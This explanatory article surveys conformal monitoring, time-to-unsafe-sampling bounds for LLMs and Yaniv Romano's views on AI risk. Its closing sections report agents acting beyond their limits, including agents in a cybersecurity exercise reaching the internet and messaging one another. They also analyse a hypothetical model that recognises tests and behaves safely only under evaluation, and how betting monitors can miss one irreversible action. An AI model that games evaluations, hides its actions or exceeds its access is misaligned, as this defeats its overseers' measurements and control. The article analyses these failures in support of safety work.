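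The monitor ranks each new image's entropy against those of earlier, normal images. A rank of u = 0.9 means that the classifier is less certain than it was for 90% of them. If nothing has changed, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so its average is 0.5. An imaginary bettor starts with a wealth of 1. Before each image, the bettor chooses a number ε between −2 and 2, using only past images, and then multiplies the wealth by

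1 + ε(u − 0.5).

With no shift, this factor averages 1, so the game is fair and the wealth is a martingale. If a failing camera makes the images blurry and u is usually above 0.5, a bettor with a positive ε gets richer. With ε = 1, an image at u = 0.9 multiplies the wealth by 1.4, and fourteen such images in a row raise it from 1 to 111.

If there is no shift, the chance that the wealth ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. If the bettor stops on reaching 100, a chance above 1% of getting there would push the average wealth above 1, which fair bets cannot do. More generally, by Ville's inequality, the wealth ever reaches 1/α with probability at most α. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) applies this inequality to tests of exchangeability. A hospital can therefore check the monitor after every patient for years and still have at most a 1% chance of ever getting a false alarm.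 With an ordinary significance test, that chance would grow with repeated checks.

The 1% figure depends on knowing the normal distribution of entropies exactly, but in practice the monitor has only a sample. If the sample is slightly unrepresentative, normal images will have an average rank a little off 0.5, and the bettor can grow rich even though nothing has changed. Older monitors avoid this by adding each new case to the reference sample, but after a shift the sample fills with shifted cases, which begin to look normal. In *Testing For Distribution Shifts with Conditional Conformal Test Martingales* (2026), another paper from Romano's group, Shaer, Bar and colleagues keep the reference sample fixed and charge the bettor a fee on every bet, proportional to the size of the bet and to the margin of error in the reference sample.

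*Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) gives the formula √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) for this margin, where n is the size of the reference sample and δ is the probability that the margin is too small. With 1,000 reference images and δ = 1%, the margin is about 0.05, so the bettor makes a steady profit only if the average rank moves above 0.55 or below 0.45. The overall chance of a false alarm is at most α + (1 − α)δ. If α is also 1%, this bound is just under 2%, about twice the bound for a known distribution.

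Shaer and colleagues report that their monitor detects shifts faster than older ones. Liu and colleagues, one of whom also worked on the original method, later found that its typical delay grew roughly ninefold when the shift came after 4,000 normal cases. During a long quiet period, the bettor keeps losing small amounts on useless bets, and after the shift it must first win them back. Their own version spreads the starting wealth over many bettors who begin at different times, so the one who begins just after the shift has lost nothing. It detected shifts two to five times faster after 4,000 to 8,000 normal cases. They also prove that some increase in delay is unavoidable with this kind of control over false alarms.

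Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, likewise report better detection than Shaer and colleagues achieved. They also prove that the size of the reference sample limits the power of every distribution-free monitor. The methods in these papers are faster than the one from Romano's group and preserve its control of false alarms. But because of the limit on power, scarce data restrict monitoring as well as calibration.

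### Detecting a shift and repairing the damage

An alarm shows that the data have changed, but not whether the change is harmful. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) found that betting monitors of the older type do not in general distinguish harmful shifts from harmless ones. In one of its simulations, only a small fraction of these monitors detected a shift that cut the classifier's accuracy by more than 10%. In *WATCH*, Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025) developed a weighted version that adapts to mild changes in the inputs and raises alarms only for harmful shifts. A monitor based on entropy can also miss harmful shifts, because a classifier that becomes wrong while remaining equally confident produces the same entropies as before.

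Bar and colleagues also use the bets to repair the model. The bettor's choice of ε is an estimate of how the entropies have shifted, and it is used to correct each image's rank from u to ½εu² + (1 − ε/2)u. With ε = 1, a rank of 0.9 becomes 0.855. The method then slightly adjusts some of the classifier's parameters to move its entropy for the image towards the value at the corrected rank. If nothing has changed, ε stays near zero and the classifier stays almost the same.

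One test used ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with 15 types of artificial corruption, such as blur. At the highest severity, adaptation raised one classifier's accuracy from 51.65% to 67.36%, compared with 64.14% for the best rival method. It raised a second classifier's accuracy from 31.44% to 38.90%, only 0.27 percentage points above the best rival. Accuracy on clean images hardly changed.

These are good results, but they concern accuracy and have no theoretical guarantee. Bar and colleagues expect the method to fail under some severe shifts, and they note that a change in how common each class is could trigger unnecessary adaptation. A hospital might see such a change in flu season. The method also does not restore the coverage of prediction sets. The coverage proof requires a scoring function that stays fixed from calibration onwards, but adaptation keeps changing it, so a threshold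 computed for the original classifier no longer guarantees coverage.

To restore the guarantee, the hospital would have to label new cases and recalibrate on them, and conditions would then have to stay stable. The monitor signals when to start this process. For patients who arrive between the shift and the recalibration, the hospital has at best the weaker bound based on total variation distance, and only if it can put an upper limit on how large the shift is.

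### Elections and seizures

In the benchmarks with random splits, the researchers made the data exchangeable by shuffling them, which nobody does with cases in the field. The researchers also designed the shifts used in the corruption tests.

The best-known field use is in election forecasting. According to Romano's slides, The Washington Post used conformalized quantile regression to "reliably project" the results of the 2020 US presidential election. In 2024 it used an enhanced version by Cherian, Bronner and Candès. The forecasts predict the votes in places still counting from the results in places that have finished, so the counties that report early serve as the calibration set.

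Early counties are exchangeable with late ones only if the order of reporting is unrelated to the model's errors. This is doubtful, because small rural counties can often finish before large cities, and counties with many postal ballots may take longer. Suppose the model predicts each county's change since the last election, and its errors in the early, mostly rural counties are within two percentage points. If the cities have swung four points further than predicted, intervals calibrated on the rural counties will miss the results in many cities.

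Forecasters have one advantage over hospitals because they know which counties are missing, along with those counties' populations and past votes. They can include these features in the model or give more weight to early counties that resemble the late ones. This helps with differences that the features explain, but not with a new swing that appears only in counties that have not yet reported.

Another limitation is that the theorem covers one new county at a time, while the public wants the state result, which is a sum over many counties. If a single cause, such as an unexpected swing among city voters, makes the model wrong in all the late-reporting counties at once, the errors add up instead of cancelling. A valid interval for the state total therefore needs assumptions about how county errors are related.

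The Post's use of the method on two election nights shows that a large newsroom found it practical under pressure, but it is much weaker evidence about coverage. A 90% interval should miss one time in ten, so a correct forecast on one night is consistent with true coverage well above or below 90%. Forecasts for hundreds of counties are not hundreds of independent tests if their errors are correlated. A more informative test would replay many past elections in the order counties reported and count how often the intervals contained the final results.

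In 2023, Segal, Romano and four co-authors applied a related technique, which controls a chosen error rate instead of coverage, to predicting epileptic seizures. They aimed to reduce false alarms, which can make patients stop trusting a warning device. False alarms have to be judged together with sensitivity, the share of seizures that the device predicts, because a device that never sounds has no false alarms but also predicts no seizures.

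Sensitivity is the harder of the two to guarantee because the number of seizures limits calibration, and a recording may contain thousands of minutes without a seizure but only a handful of seizures. With split conformal prediction, doctors would need at least nine earlier seizures from a patient to guarantee that a device will catch 90% of that patient's seizures without sounding all the time. Those seizures would also have to be exchangeable with future ones, although the patient's medication and sleep may have changed. Pooling patients provides more seizures, but the guarantee then becomes an average over patients. If researchers assign segments to calibration and testing at random, neighbouring minutes end up in both sets and the test looks easier than real use. A fairer test calibrates on earlier recordings and counts missed seizures and false alarms on later ones.

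## Language models and Romano's views on AI safety

When Romano won the SafetyBounds grant in September 2024, he announced it as funding for a project "on AI safety". The grant abstract on CORDIS lists inaccurate predictions, biased outcomes and breakdowns in use as failures, and proposes error bounds and monitoring as remedies. A model is safe in this sense if its error rate has a known limit and its users find out when the limit no longer holds. This is narrower than what many people have in mind when they talk about AI safety, which is AI systems that pursue harmful goals, deceive their operators or escape human control. The abstract does not mention language models or agents.

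*Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Freidkin and colleagues, 2025) applies the approach to language models. Romano is one of the paper's four authors, and SafetyBounds helped fund the work.

### How many responses before an unsafe one

A language model picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt can yield a different response each time. Even a model trained to avoid toxic language may produce some if enough people send it the same prompt. Davidov and colleagues give the example of asking for an old-school joke that would be inappropriate today. Most responses may be harmless, but eventually one may demean a minority.

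The time-to-unsafe-sampling, T, is the number of responses up to and including the first unsafe one. The aim is to give each prompt a lower bound L so that T is at least L with a chosen probability, such as 90%.

Suppose each response to a prompt is independently unsafe with probability p = 0.001. The first 105 responses are then all safe with probability 0.999¹⁰⁵, or 90.03%, and the first 106 with probability 89.94%. The 90% lower bound is therefore 106, which means that the first unsafe response is the 106th or a later one with a probability of at least 90%. In general,

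L = ⌈log(1 − α) / log(1 − p)⌉.

The average wait for an unsafe response is 1,000, almost ten times the bound. A 99% bound would be only 11.

An operator could use these bounds to decide which prompts need more expensive safety checks, or to compare two language models on the same prompts. Once calibrated, the method needs only a small model that reads the prompt, so it gives a bound before the language model responds.

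Nobody knows p, and unsafe responses can be very rare. If p is 0.0001, a researcher who draws 500 responses has about a 95% chance of seeing no unsafe ones, and in that case learns only that T is greater than 500. Medical statisticians have the same problem when patients are still alive at the end of a trial. They call such data censored and use survival analysis to handle it.

### Calibration on a budget

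The small model estimates quantiles of T. For a prompt x and a level τ, the quantile q_τ(x) is roughly the number of responses by which an unsafe one has appeared with probability τ. If the estimates were right, q_0.1(x) would be a 90% lower bound on T. Calibration is a search for a level τ that gives a valid bound even when the estimates are wrong.

To find out whether q_τ(x) is too high for a calibration prompt, a researcher needs to draw at most q_τ(x) responses, however long the first unsafe one takes. Even this may be too expensive to do for every prompt. The researchers therefore sample prompt i with a probability π_i of their choosing and skip it otherwise. If they sample it, they give it the weight 1/π_i. A prompt that had a one-in-four chance of selection counts four times, which makes up for similar prompts that they skipped. With n calibration prompts, the estimated miss rate at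 level τ is

(1/n) × the sum of 1/π_i over sampled prompts with T_i < q_τ(x_i).

The method picks the highest τ for which this estimate is at most α there and at every lower level.

Statisticians call these inverse-censoring weights. In a clinical trial they usually have to estimate the weights, because patients drop out for reasons nobody controls. Davidov and colleagues decide when to stop sampling, so they know the weights exactly. Their guarantee therefore holds however poor the quantile estimates are.

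Large weights are still a problem because they let a few prompts dominate the estimate. The paper's main technical contribution is a rule that allocates the budget to minimize the average weight. The rule samples each prompt with probability proportional to one over the square root of the number of responses it needs, up to a maximum of 1. Suppose one prompt needs 100 responses and another 400, and the expected total for the two must not exceed 200. Allocating an expected 100 responses to each would give sampling probabilities of 1 and 1/4, with an average weight of 2.5. The optimal probabilities are 2/3 and 1/3, which reduce the average weight to 2.25.

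### What the bounds guarantee

If no weight exceeds γ, then with probability at least 1 − δ over the data used to build the bounds,

coverage ≥ 1 − α − √((2γ² + 5) × ln(1/δ) / n).

Coverage here is the probability that T is at least L for a new prompt. The result holds for any language model and any way of judging responses, but unlike the basic conformal guarantee, it subtracts a margin from the target. In the paper's main experiment, n was about 19,900 and γ was 2. With δ = 0.05, the margin is 4.4 percentage points, so calibrating for 90% coverage guarantees only 85.6%. Calibrating for 95% would guarantee slightly over 90% but make the bounds much lower. In the example with p = 0.001, the ideal bound would fall from 106 to 52.

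The budget also limits how safe the method can show a prompt to be. To keep the weights below γ, the method caps every bound at γ times the average number of responses per prompt. With γ = 2 and an average of 1,200 responses per prompt, no bound can exceed 2,400, which is the correct 90% bound for a prompt with about one unsafe response in 23,000. Davidov and colleagues mention prompts that might need around 100 million responses before an unsafe one becomes likely. Setting γ to 100 would raise the cap to 120,000, but with the same number of prompts the margin would exceed 100 percentage points, so the method would guarantee nothing.

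The theorem treats T as a single number for each prompt, so the responses to one prompt may depend on one another. The formula linking L to p assumes independent responses. The experiments use this formula to estimate quantiles, but errors in those estimates only make the bounds less informative, and the bounds remain valid. The prompts must be independent draws from one distribution, and future prompts must come from it too. A response counts as "unsafe" if the auditor, either a person or a program, flags it.

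### The test on Llama 3.2

Davidov and colleagues tested the method on RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of 99,442 sentences for measuring how readily a language model produces toxic text. They prompted the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, a small model from Meta, to complete each sentence from its first half, and generated about 30 million responses. An automated classifier called Detoxify scored each response for toxicity, with 0.5 as the threshold for calling it unsafe.

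The researchers trained on half of the prompts, with 500 responses each. They used 10% of the prompts for validation, 20% for calibration and 20% for testing. They varied the calibration budget from 10 to 1,200 responses per prompt and ran the procedure five times at each budget with a 90% target.

The optimized method stayed close to 90% coverage at every budget, and its bounds rose as the budget grew. Without calibration, coverage was too high and the bounds were lower than necessary. A simpler calibration method, which did not use the prompt to set how long to sample, gave unstable results and missed the coverage target at small budgets. Calibrating a model of this size took little compute, about 1.8 hours on four graphics processors for the optimized method at 1,200 responses per prompt.

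In a separate simulation with 100,000 artificial prompts, the uncalibrated bounds instead had coverage below the target. Uncalibrated quantile regression was unpredictable in the same way. The optimized method's coverage was again close to 90%. The theorem guarantees only about 78% at δ = 0.05 with the simulation's settings (γ = 10 and 45,000 calibration prompts), so the guarantee appears to be quite conservative.

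The experiment did not test the assumptions, because Davidov and colleagues split the prompts at random and used Detoxify to judge the responses in both calibration and testing. Human readers might disagree with Detoxify, and the researchers acknowledge that they have not measured how much this would matter. They also exclude jailbreaks, prompts designed to defeat a model's training. A wave of jailbreaks would change the distribution of prompts.

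The guarantee is an average over prompts, and the authors warn that it need not hold for a group selected for having especially high or low bounds. An operator who relaxes the checks on prompts with high bounds is selecting such a group. More than 10% of those prompts could produce an unsafe response earlier than predicted, even if the overall rate is correct. This limitation matters more than the few percentage points lost in the theorem, because sorting prompts by risk is one of the main uses that the paper proposes.

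An operator can also check responses as the model produces them. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues use a second model to score the output and raise an alarm when the score crosses a threshold calibrated to control a chosen error rate. On mathematical reasoning and on prompts written to provoke unsafe output, this simple monitor was competitive with more elaborate ones based on sequential hypothesis testing. The betting monitors from Romano's group are also based on sequential hypothesis testing.

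### The burden of verification

Romano has discussed AI more broadly in interviews than in his papers. According to Technion's *Prof. Yaniv Romano, Member of the Young Israeli Academy* (2026), he told the Israeli news site Ynet that his research group dreams of making a more trustworthy world where AI "will reveal the truth to us".

That July, The Jerusalem Post asked him about a claim by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that AI had reached the singularity. The word often refers to runaway self-improvement, but Romano took Altman to mean that AI has become better than people at solving problems. He saw "good evidence" that current models can already do this, and was particularly struck that publicly available software had solved a mathematical problem that no one without advanced training could solve.

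Romano was concerned about how people would check the results. He said that mistakes in code or simple tasks are easy to find, but that models can now produce thousands of results that would take the best mathematicians years to reach, and checking them takes even longer. He called this "the burden of verification" and considered it much heavier than the burden of building the models. He also expected it to grow, because people who rely on AI for answers, as a child relies on a parent, may lose the skill to check them. AI companies now employ leading mathematicians to do this work, and Romano asked who would do it in ten or twenty years if today's students let AI think for them. He wanted universities to respond by keeping the standards of earlier generations.

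Machine-checked proofs weaken the first part of this argument. An AI system can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a small, well-understood program then checks every step. Checking can take only minutes even if the proof is too long for anyone to read, and nobody has to trust the system that wrote it. Such proofs became much more common in 2026.

People still have to check that the formal statement expresses what they intend. A correct proof can establish the wrong theorem if a definition is slightly wrong or an extra assumption makes the statement trivial. Reading a statement is far less work than reading a proof, but it still takes the expertise that Romano fears will disappear. Most AI output also has no formal proof, and a proof checker can't determine whether a patient has a concussion or whether a proposed drug works.

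Romano's own methods could help with such claims, but the work of verifying answers limits them too. If an expert needs a month to confirm each calibration answer, the 99 examples needed for a useful 99% guarantee would take more than eight years of work. The guarantee would apply to new problems that resemble those 99, but the most interesting problems are often unlike any that people have solved before.

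### Rogue agents and access

Romano spoke about a different kind of risk in September 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents had acted outside their limits. In The Jerusalem Post's *Technion professor encouraged by OpenAI, Anthropic's willingness to control AI*, he called it encouraging that the people leading AI development "speak openly about the risks and take steps to address them".

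Romano described a "rogue" system as one that does things its operators did not intend or allow, such as hiding its actions or resisting attempts to stop it. This "doesn't require malicious intent", he said, because a system can do unexpected harm while pursuing the objective that people gave it. The danger depends on what the system can do and what it can reach. A system that can move money or control critical infrastructure can do much more damage than one without such access. He added that limits on access have to be enforced, and that in some cases the protections had not been strong enough.

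He was nevertheless optimistic. He found the long-term effects of AI hard to predict, but said that problems that had seemed out of reach a few months earlier could now be tackled, and that this could improve people's lives in many fields.

The same article reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slowing the improvement of AI models. Romano welcomed the openness but neither endorsed nor rejected the call. He does not appear to have publicly stated a view on extinction risk, a pause in AI development or regulation.

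### Statistical guarantees and capable agents

Many AI safety researchers worry that a capable agent may meet situations unlike any in its tests, or may behave differently when it recognizes a test. The following comparison of these concerns with Romano's methods is inferred from the theorems and is not a view he has expressed.

A model that recognizes tests could defeat the calibration. Suppose it gives only safe responses to the training and calibration prompts, but one response in a hundred is unsafe in real use. The method finds no unsafe responses and returns the highest bounds that the budget allows, say 2,400. In use, an unsafe response almost always occurs long before the 2,400th, so coverage is close to zero instead of 90%. More test data would not help, because all of it would be equally misleading. The correction for distribution shift would require a limit on how much behaviour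 differs between testing and use, which the testers don't know.

Operators could avoid this particular problem by calibrating on a random sample of real use. The model would then have no test to recognize, and the sampled cases would resemble the others as long as conditions stayed the same. This is practical for toxic text, where an unsafe response in the sample does limited harm. It is much less acceptable for an agent that controls a power grid, because the calibration data would have to include real accidents.

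Calibration data is harder to collect for new situations. The Jerusalem Post describes findings on the OpenAI incident by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. In a closed cybersecurity exercise, 1,200 agents found a way onto the internet, set up a message board and exchanged 70,000 messages. Some of them mistook other agents' messages for part of their original instructions. Calibration data from agents working alone would not have contained anything like this. The exercise also would not count as 1,200 independent cases for future calibration, because the agents influenced one another.

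The tolerable error rate is also much lower when one error can be catastrophic. If an agent takes 10,000 actions a day and 99.9% of them are safe, it takes ten unsafe actions a day. To guarantee a miss rate of one in a million without excluding every action, split conformal prediction needs at least 999,999 calibration cases.

Other researchers are pursuing mathematical proofs of safety instead of statistical guarantees, an approach often called "guaranteed safe AI". *Safeguarded AI*, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), is developing tools for writing formal world models and safety specifications, and for checking proofs that a system meets those specifications. Such a proof covers every situation the world model allows, including those nobody has observed. If it covers everything the system could do, it holds even if the system can tell when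 it is being tested.

The main objection is that the proof applies only to a model of the world. Engineers may be able to describe a power grid well enough for a useful proof, but nobody knows how to write a complete model of how a conversation affects a vulnerable person. A capable agent might also find a way to cause harm that the model omits. Statistical methods have an advantage here because people can label toxic responses without defining toxicity formally. The two approaches can be combined, much as in the control systems that Simeone and Romano describe. A conformal interval gives a range for tomorrow's electricity demand, and a proof shows that a plan is safe throughout that range. The resulting guarantee requires exchangeable demand data and a correct world model.

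Monitoring after deployment can reveal that an agent behaves differently in use than in tests, but a betting monitor needs a run of unusual cases before it raises an alarm. It therefore works best when failures accumulate and each one is tolerable. If an agent behaves normally thousands of times and then takes one irreversible action, the alarm comes too late. Restricting the agent's access, which Romano emphasized in September, can prevent such an action without anyone having to predict it.
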